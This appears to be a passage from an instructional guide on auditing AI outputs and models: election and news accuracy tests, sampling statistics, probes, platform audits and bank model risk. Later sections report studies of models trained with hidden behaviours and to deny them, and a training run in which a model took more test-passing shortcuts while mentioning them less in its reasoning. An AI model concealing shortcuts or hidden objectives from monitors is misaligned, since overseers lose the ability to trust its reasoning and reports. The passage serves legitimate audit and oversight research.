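| The calls caused the fall | Staff thought the season might explain part of it | False certainty |
| Calls reduce complaints in general | The trial covered two branches for three months | Overgeneralisation |
| Customers rated the calls 4.6 | Nobody collected ratings | Invented fact |
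| Harlow found the same in Canada | There is no such study | Invented reference |
| Every branch should adopt the calls | The trial report recommends nothing, but the manager's request favoured the idea | Agreeing with the user |
| (nothing in the paragraph) | Settling a claim took 20% longer | Selective omission |

A claim can match its source and still be false. The model copied 80 and 60 correctly, but if the staff counted complaints from only one of the two branches, both figures are wrong. The auditor therefore recalculates important numbers from the original records where possible, and checks which total the model divided by. Here it divided by 60 instead of 80. A claim can also be true even if the cited source doesn't support it, so the auditor records accuracy and support separately.

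Auditors need to check whether each cited work exists and whether it supports the claim. Invented references have turned up even in consultancy reports that governments paid for. It is easier to prove that a reference is invented than to prove that a real article is about something else, because the second requires someone to read the article.

Tracing claims can't reveal the omission in the last row of the table, because there is no claim to trace. The auditor has to read the source and list what a complete summary would need, preferably before seeing the AI version. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) describes how researchers at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies disinformation, worked this way when they tested chatbots on US election rules. For each question, they wrote out the basic answer and every deadline, exception and pending change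 in the law that a voter would need. Such a list is partly a value judgement, because someone has to decide, for example, that two extra days per claim matter to the board.

### News answers, checked by journalists

The best-known test of this kind is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 common questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages. The questions came from real searches and included "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" Then 271 journalists rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had produced them. They counted an accuracy issue as significant if it could materially mislead a reader.

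They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. The ranking of the assistants depended heavily on the criterion:

| Share of answers with a significant issue | Gemini | ChatGPT | Copilot | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy (apart from quotations) | 14% | 20% | 18% | 16% |
| Sourcing | 72% | 24% | 15% | 15% |
| Missing context | 13% | 10% | 23% | 10% |
| Any of the study's criteria | 76% | 36% | 37% | 30% |

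Gemini had the fewest serious factual errors but by far the most serious sourcing problems. Many of its answers were right, but a reader couldn't have confirmed that from the sources it gave. In one answer it cited a satirical radio segment as evidence that Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute. Of the 1,053 answers with direct quotations, 12% had significant errors in them.

False certainty was common too. The assistants declined to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions, including extra ones that some broadcasters added. Copilot named Francis as the current Pope and gave the date of his death in the same answer.

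The broadcasters aren't neutral, since they compete with AI companies for readers and used the report to call for regulation. They also told the assistants to use the broadcasters' material where possible, which most users wouldn't do. However, project teams re-checked every significant issue journalists flagged. This removes false alarms but doesn't find errors the journalists missed, so the study may be too lenient in this respect.

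The BBC had run a smaller test six months earlier. Among the AI answers it assessed, the share with significant issues fell from 51% of 362 in the first test to 37% of 237 in the second. A two-proportion z-test gives a z of about 3.4, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But some of the improvement may come from easier questions. The broadcasters had to finalise the second set further in advance, so it covered fewer fast-moving stories, which assistants handle badly.

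All these figures describe old models, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* says the EBU wanted to continue the research on a rolling basis, but Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (July 2026) still relied on the 2025 results.

Unlike the broadcasters before it, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked chatbots the same questions every day. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* covers ten weeks of answers from leading chatbots to 22 questions. Many answers were reliable, but the chatbots repeatedly gave outdated facts and presented rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. Some answers also changed from day to day. If a chatbot gets a question wrong on three days in ten, an auditor who asks once has a 70% chance of seeing a correct answer.

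### Conclusions broader than the study

A summary can overstate a finding without containing a single invented fact. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, looked for three changes of wording that broaden a conclusion:

- dropping a quantity, so that "75% of participants improved" becomes "patients improve";
- moving from the past tense to the present;
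- turning a result into a recommendation.

One study compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the originals, 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles from leading journals. Six of the ten models broadened the abstracts' conclusions more often than chance would explain. The Claude models did not, and ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 were among the worst.

Telling ChatGPT-4o to avoid inaccuracies made it draw broad conclusions more often when it summarized medical abstracts. Of 100 abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion, compared with 65 of the summaries it wrote after a plain request and 80 of those it wrote when told to avoid inaccuracies. An auditor shouldn't accept an instruction to be accurate as a safeguard unless somebody has tested it. Lowering the model's *temperature*, which controls how random its wording is, from 0.7 to zero cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%.

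The researchers also compared the models' summaries with human experts' summaries of the same medical articles. The odds of containing a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high for the models' summaries. The researchers report this as nearly five times as likely, but the ratio of probabilities is smaller. If 30% of the human summaries contained a broad conclusion, for example, about 68% of the models' summaries would, a little over twice the share.

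The method measures wording, and a broadly worded conclusion is sometimes justified. "Smoking causes cancer", for example, is in the present tense and gives no quantity. Peters and Chin-Yee judged whether each summary went further than its source, which is a fair standard for someone who asked for a summary, but they did not judge whether the evidence supported each generalisation. The newest models they tested date from early 2025, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

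### Voting questions and the choice of interface

The day before the November 2026 US midterm elections, the broadcaster NPR published *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), which reported on a test of ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two Google search features. The consultancy Dewey Square Group was running the test for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG).

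Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports that in October, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. Claude's answers were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten.

Anthropic objected that IFPG had done part of its testing through the API, which lets programmers send requests straight to a model. Some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active there. IFPG replied that Claude's answers through the API and the website were comparable, but it based this on an internal comparison.

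The objection is reasonable in principle, because a consumer product can add a system prompt, filters and election notices to the model, any of which could change an answer. Organisers of a 2024 election test, writing in the Las Vegas Sun, conceded that developer interfaces (APIs) don't always give the same answers as the chatbots, but pointed out that other companies build products on these interfaces. A test through the API is therefore evidence about the model and those products, but weaker evidence about what a voter sees on Claude's website.

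To settle the dispute, someone would have to ask both versions the same questions on the same day and count the pairs of answers in which only one was right, as in a matched-input test. Even that result would become outdated as the versions changed. For example, Anthropic says it recently changed the website's default instructions to improve how Claude handles requests for voting advice.

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's test doesn't resolve it either. In June 2026, de la Fuente and colleagues put 2,400 questions to six models, five of them through an API. GPT-5.5 answered 89% of the ordinary English questions accurately and completely, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 64%. Meta's Muse Spark, the only one tested as a consumer product, scored lowest at 61%. The six models' average fell from 71% in English to 55% in Spanish, mostly because answers left out details that voters needed. The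 researchers had picked ten states with changing or disputed rules, so the national rates are probably higher.

Headline figures from such tests vary widely, partly because researchers count different things. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a third test, by the evaluation company Forum AI. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) adds that the chatbots often gave wrong or biased answers with misleading confidence.

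| Test of election answers | Narrower measure | Broader measure |
|---|---|---|
| Forum AI | Nearly 36% had a factual error | 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources |
| de la Fuente and colleagues, in English | 12% were outdated or inaccurate | 29%, counting incomplete answers too |
| IFPG | 5.9% could mislead a voter | 13.9% were outdated or inaccurate |

### Agreeing with the user

The auditor can repeat the request without the manager's opinion to find out whether the insurer's model recommended the phone calls because the manager liked them. If the recommendation disappears, it came from the opinion in the request. A companion toolkit from the BBC and EBU lists this fault, often called sycophancy, under oversensitivity to the wording of a prompt.

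Auditors can also build a false claim into the question. De la Fuente and colleagues did this with disputed claims on topics such as voting machines and non-citizen voters, and no model endorsed the claims more than 4% of the time in English. However, Muse Spark took no clear position in 22% of its answers, and Gemini in 18%. Results were weaker in an August 2026 test of foreign propaganda, in which chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time (NPR, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, 2026). Morgan Wack, who studies digital persuasion at the University of Zurich, told NPR that such figures need to be compared with those for ordinary search engines, which were never perfectly neutral.

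Auditors should also include true premises, because a test with only false ones would reward a model that rejects every premise. In the broadcasters' study, someone asked Gemini why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space. Gemini replied that they hadn't been and that the user might be thinking of a film, but two astronauts had spent nine months on the space station instead of the planned eight days.

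### How many claims to check

A long report can contain a thousand claims, so auditors usually check a sample. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* randomly chosen claims is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest error rate that a clean sample leaves plausible, at 95% confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is roughly 3/*n*.

If an auditor checks 60 claims and finds no errors, the upper 95% confidence limit on the error rate is about 5%. With 300 claims and no errors, it is about 1%. A single error among the 60 would raise the limit to about 8%. Even a 1% error rate may be too high, because a report with 50 claims would then have about a 40% chance of containing at least one error.

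The formula assumes that errors are independent, but they tend to cluster, because a model that misreads a table will get several claims wrong at once. If an auditor samples *n* claims, *m* from each report, and ρ is the correlation between errors in the same report, the sample is equivalent to about *n*/[1 + (*m* − 1)ρ] independent claims. For 300 claims, ten from each of 30 reports, with ρ at 0.2, this is about 107, and the limit rises from 1% to nearly 3%. Taking fewer claims from each report and sampling more reports would lower the limit.

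Random sampling also gives a misspelt name the same weight as a wrong deadline. In IFPG's test, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones, so a voter who relied on them could have lost the chance to register. States United's *AI and Elections* says such rules differ between states and even precincts, and change with each election.

Rare but serious cases may not appear in a random sample. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) estimates that 0.51% of US conversations on Claude's website are about elections or voting. A random sample of 300 conversations would contain one or two of these on average, and about a fifth of such samples would contain none.

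Auditors check every claim that could change a decision, such as a dose, a legal deadline or the figure behind a budget, and a random sample of the rest. They need to report the two results separately. Suppose a report has 1,000 claims, 50 of them critical, and the auditor finds 10 errors in the critical claims and 1 in a random sample of 100 others. Combining the results gives 11 errors in 150 claims, or 7%, while the best estimate for the whole report is about 2%. Neither figure shows that a fifth of the critical claims are wrong.

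### What automated checkers catch

Software can do some of these checks. It can look up whether a cited article exists, recalculate a percentage, and search a source for the exact words of a quotation. Perplexity once quoted a British union leader as saying that members "cannot withstand drastic pay reductions", but the wording in the BBC article it cited was "can't afford to have savage pay cuts". An exact search would flag the altered quotation. It would miss another error from the broadcasters' study, in which ChatGPT attributed a Ukrainian minister's words to President Zelensky, because the words were in the source. Lookups can also wrongly flag a real article as nonexistent when it is behind a paywall or missing from the database.

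Automated checkers use a language model to judge whether a passage supports a claim. In *FActScore* (2023), Sewon Min and colleagues split AI-written biographies into short facts and calculated the share that Wikipedia supported. *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024), by Jerry Wei and colleagues, used Google searches instead. Its checker agreed with human raters on 72% of about 16,000 facts. When the researchers examined 100 of the disagreements themselves, they sided with the checker in 76, which shows that human ratings also contain errors.

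The share of supported facts does not measure omissions. A summary of the insurer's trial containing only "complaints fell from 80 to 60 per 1,000 claims" would score 100%. Auditors also cannot treat citations as a sign of quality, since de la Fuente and colleagues found no clear relationship between how models cited sources and how accurate they were. Jordaan (2026), in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, reports that chatbots can get the facts right and still lend conspiracy theories some legitimacy through poor context. A fact-by-fact checker would pass such answers.

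A checker may also share the errors of the system it checks. If both rely on the same outdated web page, the checker will confirm the mistake. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues found that in one large set of results, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies built them. Checks that don't depend on a model's judgement, such as recalculating from the original records, avoid much of this problem.

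An auditor can measure what a checker misses by planting errors of each kind, including swapped names and deleted caveats, in accurate reports. If the checker catches a share *s* of the planted errors and later finds no errors in *n* claims, the upper limit on the true error rate is about 3/(*sn*), instead of the 3/*n* that would apply if it caught every error. For example, if a checker that catches 60% of errors finds none in 300 claims, the true error rate could still plausibly be 1.7%.

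People should also re-check a large enough sample of the claims that the software passed. De la Fuente and colleagues had a language model classify all the answers to their loaded questions and reviewed 5% by hand, which would be about 30 of 600. They put the model's accuracy at between 92% and 100%. Even if it had made no mistakes in those 30, its true error rate could plausibly have been nearly 10%.

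## Testing from outside a deployed system and from inside the model

Anthropic objected to IFPG's election test because part of it used a developer interface instead of the website that voters use. Outside auditors can avoid that objection by studying the finished product, with its filters, personalisation and stored history. They see the answers people receive but usually have to guess at the cause of any distortion. Someone who can inspect the model may find a cause without learning how often it affects users.

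### Ways to observe a platform

*Auditing Algorithms* (2014), by Christian Sandvig and colleagues, describes five ways to look for discrimination on internet platforms. One is to read the source code, but companies rarely permit this, and the code of a system that learns from data shows little about what the system has learned. The other four work from outside. The simplest is to ask users what the platform showed them, but people forget, and they can't report what it didn't show them.

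In a *scraping* audit, a program sends a platform many requests and saves the results. Latanya Sweeney's 2013 study of Google's adverts was an early audit that used repeated searches. According to *AI auditing*, the adverts were 25% more likely to suggest an arrest record when the searched name sounded Black. A scraper usually receives what an anonymous visitor would, so it misses most personalisation.

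*Sock puppets* are simulated user accounts with invented histories. The auditor compares what the platform shows each account, which makes this a matched-input test on a live product. But the accounts may not behave like people, and a new account lacks a real one's years of history. AI assistants that remember past conversations make this problem worse. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues, 2026) points out that a single-request test captures only the first appearance of a cue such as the user's name, while the assistant may keep using that cue in later sessions. When the researchers varied Chilean names across nine kinds of task and three models, the answers differed most consistently on employment.

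Sandvig and colleagues' last method is to recruit real people as testers. Many researchers now ask volunteers to donate data instead, either through a browser extension or by downloading their own records, which European data protection law entitles them to do. Volunteers are rarely typical users, and their data must be compared with a baseline. In 2021, Mozilla reported that 71% of the YouTube videos its volunteers regretted watching had come from YouTube's recommendations. But a YouTube executive had earlier said that recommendations drove more than 70% of viewing time, so we would expect about the same figure even if recommended videos were no worse than others. Mozilla also found that people regretted recommended videos more often than ones they had searched for, which is better evidence that recommended videos were worse.

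Companies can also pay outsiders to find problems. In a 2021 *bias bounty*, Twitter released the program it used to crop photographs and offered prizes for showing how it could do harm. The winner, Bogdan Kulynych, altered pictures of faces and showed that the program favoured young, slim and light-skinned ones. Bounties are good at finding faults that the developers never thought of, but they can't show how common those faults are, and the company chooses which system to open to testing.

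### Simulated accounts on TikTok

In *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025), Hazem Ibrahim and colleagues ran 323 experiments with sock puppet accounts in Texas, New York and Georgia. Each account first watched videos that favoured one party, and the researchers then recorded what TikTok recommended. The accounts watched about 394,000 videos between 30 April and 11 November 2024.

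Accounts with a Republican history received about 11.8% more recommendations that matched their party than accounts with a Democratic history did. Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more recommendations from the opposing side. The gaps appeared in all three states and remained after the researchers adjusted for likes, views and other signs of popularity.

This is good evidence that the two kinds of account received different treatment, but it doesn't explain why. TikTok might have favoured one side deliberately, or its software might have learned that certain videos keep people watching. Videos attacking the other party accounted for most of the gap, which fits the second explanation but doesn't rule out the first. TikTok could investigate by switching off one signal at a time and rerunning its recommendations, which an outsider can't do.

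As with the hospital software, whether the gap is a distortion depends on the system's target. TikTok's target may simply be to hold people's attention.

### A crowd audit of AI agents

People increasingly let AI agents make small decisions for them, such as how to book an appointment. Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, looked for stereotypes in decisions like these. They took 268 activities from a US government survey of how people spend their time and paired each one with race, gender identity and political ideology, which made 804 combinations. For each combination, GPT-5.4 wrote a situation with two reasonable options and then played 20 invented people from each group. The researchers measured the disparity as

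highest group's rate of choosing an option − lowest group's rate.

In one case, only 25% of the "very conservative" characters completed the census online, compared with 100% of the other characters.

The researchers kept 506 cases with a statistically significant disparity. They were searching for bias, so this number doesn't measure how common it is. If a situation produced no clear gap, GPT-5.4 could rewrite it up to three times, and four independent tries at a 5% threshold have a 19% chance of at least one false alarm. The researchers didn't correct for the repeated tries. But when they reran 306 cases on Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-Max, the groups came out in the same order in 93% and 94% of them respectively, which chance can't explain. The other models played the same characters, though, so any stereotypes in the written biographies would have carried over.

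Some patterns recurred across unrelated situations. In 20 cases that involved a choice between formal and informal channels, Native American and Pacific Islander characters chose the formal one 39.9% of the time, compared with 57.4% for White, Black and Asian characters. An agent that repeatedly chose the informal channel for a real user, such as by texting a plumber instead of requesting a written estimate, would leave that user with fewer records for a complaint or a refund. In nearly half of the cases, all 20 characters in at least one group made the same choice, even though the model had given them different personalities.

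A crowd of 500 American adults saw the 306 cases two at a time and chose which of each pair deserved a review, making 8,010 choices in all. When different people saw the same pair, they chose the same case only 52.9% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Their pooled choices still showed some shared priorities. Seventy cases ranked clearly above or below average, compared with about 17 when the researchers shuffled the choices at random.

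People gave priority to high-stakes decisions and to cases where a whole group had made the same choice. The size of the disparity mattered only for political ideology. An auditor who ranks problems only by the size of the disparity would therefore order them differently from the public.

The participants' written reasons show that the method may miss a stereotype when participants share it. In one case, female characters were more likely than male ones to set off an outdoor siren when a stranger came to the door. One participant objected that this made women look frightened, while another thought it "definitely fits". The participants were also not a representative sample of the public or of the groups portrayed. Alexander and colleagues recommend keeping a record of dissenting views alongside the ranking.

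The model in the study was also told which group to play, while an agent in real use may have to infer the user's group. Such an agent also takes many steps instead of making one choice.

### Legal and technical barriers

Most platforms' terms of service forbid scraping and fake accounts. In the United States, researchers long feared prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law. Sandvig and others challenged it in court, and in 2020 a federal judge concluded that breaking a website's terms is not in itself a crime under that law. A company can still sue for breach of contract or close a researcher's account. In 2021, Facebook closed the accounts of a team at New York University whose volunteers were sharing the political adverts they saw.

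Platforms can also block automated visitors, limit how many requests an account makes, or charge for access. X, formerly Twitter, ended free access to its data interface in 2023. Even a permitted test can be hard to interpret, because a platform may change its software halfway through or show different users different versions.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to commission audits and to give qualifying researchers access to some data. Under Article 40, these researchers can get data that are already public, such as posts and view counts. Since 29 October 2025, they can also apply for non-public data through a national regulator. Applicants for non-public data must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and be studying "systemic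 risks" in the EU, such as harm to elections or fundamental rights.

Non-public data can include the results of a platform's own experiments, which would bring researchers much closer to finding the cause of a disparity like the one on TikTok. If the platform doesn't have the data, or if access would endanger security or trade secrets, it may ask the regulator to change the request. Most journalists don't qualify for this access, and the law gives nobody a right to examine an insurer's résumé screener.

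Researchers can't count on companies to comply promptly. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing access to public data.

### What access to the model adds

White-box access lets an auditor inspect a language model's weights and its *internal activity*, the numbers it calculates while processing a text. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need more than the ability to send queries. An auditor with white-box access can calculate which edit to an input would change the output most, instead of finding it by trial and error. The auditor can also alter the internal activity, or retrain the model slightly to bring out behaviour it doesn't normally show.

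Suppose the résumé screener uses 40 yes-or-no facts about each applicant. Those facts can combine in about a trillion ways, so an auditor who can only send queries will never test them all. If the screener is a simple weighted sum, an auditor with the weights can see how many points it deducts for a career break. A large language model is harder to inspect, because it has billions of weights and most of them have no obvious meaning.

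Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see what they call "outside-the-box" information, including training data, code and the developers' own test results. For the screener, this would include the managers' ratings. Companies object that sharing weights could expose trade secrets or let someone steal the model. The researchers reply that auditors can work in a secure room on the company's premises, or through an interface that runs their analyses without releasing the weights.

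### Searching for behaviour that someone planted

Researchers can test whether inside access helps by planting a problem in a model and asking people to find it. In 2025, Anthropic gave a model a hidden objective and asked several teams to find it. For *AuditBench* (2026), researchers gave a similar task to an AI agent. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as deferring too much to users or opposing AI regulation. They also trained the models not to admit to the behaviour when asked.

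The investigator was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers gave it different tools and compared how often it identified the planted behaviour. Some tools changed how the agent prompted the model being tested, and others read or altered that model's internal activity. A third group used a second AI model to write many varied prompts.

The agent did best with black-box tools, especially those that generated many prompts. Some white-box tools helped, but others that worked well when tested alone did little for the agent, apparently because it could not make good use of what they revealed. Behaviour was easier to find when a model had learned it from documents describing the behaviour than when it had learned it from examples.

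These results show that inside access helps only as far as the auditor can interpret the evidence. Such access could still be useful, since Haiku 4.5 was a small model and an expert might have read the same evidence better. The models' problems were also deliberately designed, and a bias that develops by accident may be harder to recognise.

### Probes, and when they miss bias

A *probe* is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity. To build one for gender, an auditor gives the model sentences such as "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor", records the internal activity for each, and trains the probe to tell the two groups apart. The usual measure of how well it does this is the AUC, the chance that the probe scores a random sentence from one group above a random one from the other.

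In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, Hai and Li (2026) used linear probes to test six open models for information about gender, race, religion and age. When every sentence contained a word that indicated the attribute, the probes' AUC was 1.000 for all 24 combinations of model and attribute. When only 30% of the sentences contained such a word, the AUC for the same models fell to between 0.67 and 0.73.

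Simple arithmetic explains most of the fall. Let α be the share of texts that contain a telling word, and suppose the probe recognises such words perfectly. It then ranks a pair of texts correctly if at least one of them has such a word. If neither does, which happens with probability (1 − α)², it can only guess. The best possible result is therefore

AUC = 1 − (1 − α)²/2.

With α at 0.3, this is 0.755. The measured values were a little lower because the probes were trained on only 300 texts. If an auditor reports a score of 1.0 or 0.7 without giving α, the score mostly reflects the choice of test sentences.

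The same reasoning shows how many texts an audit needs. A useless probe has an AUC of 0.5 on average, and with *n* texts split evenly between two groups, chance moves it by about 1/√(3*n*). When α is small, the best probe's AUC is only about α above 0.5. For that difference to pass the usual 5% test, α has to exceed 1.645/√(3*n*), so

*n* must be greater than about 0.9/α².

If 5% of texts contain a telling word, the auditor needs about 360 texts for a 50% chance of detecting the signal and about 820 for an 80% chance. If 1% do, the auditor needs about 9,000 and 20,600. Real probes need still more texts. On artificial data with weaker signals, trained probes needed α to be 2 to 2.5 times higher than theory suggested. Hai and Li conclude that an auditor who finds nothing with too small a sample should call the audit "underpowered" rather than call the model unbiased.

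Probes can also give false positives. Researchers often divide the same texts into training and test sets in several ways and average the results. When Hai and Li treated five such divisions as independent experiments, a test meant to give false positives 5% of the time gave them between 22% and 37% of the time on data with no signal. They fixed this by assuming 40% more random variation than the standard formula gives.

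Five of the six models were GPT-2 and BERT models from 2018 and 2019, and most of the sentences came from templates. A more basic limit is that any model that handles English correctly has to distinguish "he" from "she", so detecting gender with a probe doesn't show that the model is biased. The auditor must also show that the model uses gender to make a decision that gender shouldn't affect.

After finding gaps in hiring decisions with realistic prompts, Karvonen and Marks identified the patterns of internal activity that corresponded to race and gender, removed them while the models judged résumés, and measured the gaps again. The gaps usually fell below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5, which is evidence that the patterns had been influencing the decisions. A probe alone could not have shown this influence.

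### Is a model's written explanation evidence?

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but that reasoning may not reveal what caused a decision. In Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), researchers slipped hints about the answer into test questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Claude 4 Sonnet's failure to mention race and gender in Karvonen and Marks's résumé test fits this pattern.

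Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, unconnected with any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also affected the written reasoning. A shortcut means earning a good score without doing the task properly, for instance by writing code that passes the tests but doesn't work.

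| Over the course of training | Change |
|---|---|
| Talk of shortcuts in the written reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

An auditor who read only the reasoning would have reported a large improvement while the behaviour got worse. If the number of shortcuts rose by 26%, as the signs of them did, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there would be 126 at the end, and the number left unmentioned would have risen from 11 to 46.

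In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty caused the change, although this is only one comparison between small runs. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) uses the case to explain why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

A model may also be able to control what it writes there. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores very highly on a test of this ability, and that nobody knew this when the model was released because the test didn't exist yet.

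The reasoning is still useful. Guan, Wang and colleagues found in *Monitoring Monitorability* that a monitor detects misbehaviour better when it can read a model's reasoning than when it sees only the model's actions. They judged that most leading models can be monitored fairly well, though not perfectly. If the résumé screener writes "this applicant took a career break, so I'll rank her lower", the auditor has a strong lead and can check it by removing the break and running the application again. If the reasoning doesn't mention the break, the auditor has learned very little and should still run the test.

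Auditors should also ask the developer whether training ever rewarded or penalised the reasoning, and whether the text they are reading is the original reasoning. Several developers show users only a summary written by another model.

### Which claims each level of access supports

| What the auditor has | A claim it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs that users received | "These users got these results" | The cause, and what other users got |
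| The ability to send queries | "Changing this detail changes this version's output" | The mechanism, and inputs nobody tried |
| Written reasoning | "The model gave this reason" | Whether that reason affected the answer |
| Training data and design records | "The developers trained it on ratings that mark down part-timers" | How much this changes the outputs |
| Weights and internal activity | "This internal pattern affects this decision" | How often it does so in real use |

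Access to a model's internals doesn't replace testing from outside. Cen and Alur point out that a query-based test works on any kind of model, so an auditor can repeat it unchanged when a company replaces its system. A probe must be retrained for every new model.

An auditor who inspects a model's weights also has to check that the model matches the product people use. The product may run a compressed copy, or add a system prompt and retrieved documents. The auditor can send the same few hundred requests to both and compare the answers. Because a language model's answers vary, each request has to be sent to both several times. If answers differ more between the two than between repeated runs of either one, the findings from the weights may not apply to the product.

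## How banks and other institutions manage model risk

A large bank runs hundreds of models and has to decide which ones to check, how thoroughly and how often. Bank regulators use the term *model risk* for the harm that can come from a model that is wrong, or from a sound model used for the wrong job. For example, a model might accurately predict defaults on car loans, but a bank that used it to decide which restaurants to lend to could lose a lot of money.

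The US Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences". Its examples, such as errors in financial statements, are mostly harms to the bank. A bank can therefore manage its model risk well and still treat applicants badly, as long as this doesn't lead to expensive lawsuits or lost business.

### One credit model, from inventory to retirement

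Banks list every model in an inventory and rank the models by importance. They test each model during development, have other staff validate it, approve it, monitor it in use and eventually retire it.

Suppose a bank makes five-year personal loans of $10,000, earning $1,000 on each one that is repaid and losing $9,000 on each default. The bank builds a model that estimates each applicant's chance of default, and rejects anyone above 10%. That cut-off comes from the earlier formula for weighing two kinds of mistake, which gives 1,000/(1,000 + 9,000), or 10%.

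The model's target is flawed. The developers label a loan a default if the borrower falls 90 days behind in the first year. But branch staff can grant a payment holiday, which resets the count of days overdue, and they grant it more readily to customers they have known for years. In this example, the bank later loses money on the loans with payment holidays anyway.

| | Long-standing customers | New customers |
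|---|---|---|
| Loans | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Loans that lose money | 80 | 80 |
| Of those, loans with a payment holiday | 40 | 10 |
| Recorded defaults | 40, or 4% | 70, or 7% |

A model trained on these records will score new customers as riskier than long-standing ones, although the two groups are equally risky. If a long-standing customer and a new customer each have a 12% chance of costing the bank money, and the same pattern holds for them, the model will score them at 6% and 10.5% respectively, and only the long-standing customer will get the loan.

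The bank records the model in its inventory, along with the model's owner, its purpose and the systems that use its scores. The inventory may not include the 10% cut-off. If the cut-off belongs to a credit policy that the lending department owns, the validators may check the scores without checking how the bank uses them.

Next the bank ranks the model by importance, or *materiality*. Under the US guidance, this depends on the model's purpose and its exposure, such as the size of the loan portfolio it affects. A model behind $2 billion of loans would rank near the top, while one that chose which struggling borrowers got payment holidays might rank low because it involved less money, even though its decisions would matter a lot to those borrowers. Ranking models this way is itself a value judgement, and it affects how closely anyone examines the value judgements within each model.

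The developers then test the model on loans they left out of its training data, including loans from a later period. Like the résumé screener, the model passes because those loans have the same flawed label.

Validators start by examining the model's *conceptual soundness*, meaning its design, assumptions and choice of data. This is the best chance to catch the flaw before launch. A validator who asks branch staff how they record a default will probably hear about payment holidays, which the developers' file may not mention.

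In *outcomes analysis*, validators compare the model's predictions with what happened, so the result depends on which outcome they choose. If they use recorded defaults, the predictions match exactly, at 4% for long-standing customers and 7% for new ones. If they instead count loans that lost money, they expect 40 among the 1,000 long-standing customers and find 80. The standard deviation is about 6, so chance can't explain the difference. Losses on a five-year loan take years to appear, so validators testing a model before launch need data on old loans whose terms have ended.

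A committee then approves the model, rejects it or attaches conditions. It is likely to miss the judgement about errors unless a member asks whose losses the bank counted. The $1,000 in the formula is the bank's lost profit when it turns away someone who would have repaid. Suppose that person borrows elsewhere and pays $800 more in interest. If the bank counted this cost too, the cut-off would be 1,800/(1,800 + 9,000), or about 17%, and applicants with a risk of default between 10% and 17% would get loans. Comparing the model's predictions with outcomes can't show which cut-off is right, because both cut-offs use the same probabilities.

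*Ongoing monitoring*, the third part of validation, continues for as long as the bank uses the model. Banks often calculate a population stability index, which compares the share of applicants in each score band now (*a*) with the share when the developers built the model (*e*):

PSI = the sum, over all bands, of (*a* − *e*) × ln(*a*/*e*).

Suppose 50%, 30% and 20% of applicants used to fall in the low-, medium- and high-risk bands, and the shares are now 40%, 30% and 30%. The index is about 0.06. By convention, banks worry little about values below 0.1 and investigate values above 0.25. The index shows only whether the mix of scores has changed, so it would not reveal the flawed label, but a change of policy might. If the bank stopped granting payment holidays, recorded defaults among long-standing customers would double from 4% to 8%, and the bank would have to explain the increase.

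When a bank retires a model, staff have to check whether anything else still uses its scores. They may discover that the credit card team has been using them for years to set credit limits, and that nobody ever validated the scores for that purpose.

### Who can tell the developers they are wrong?
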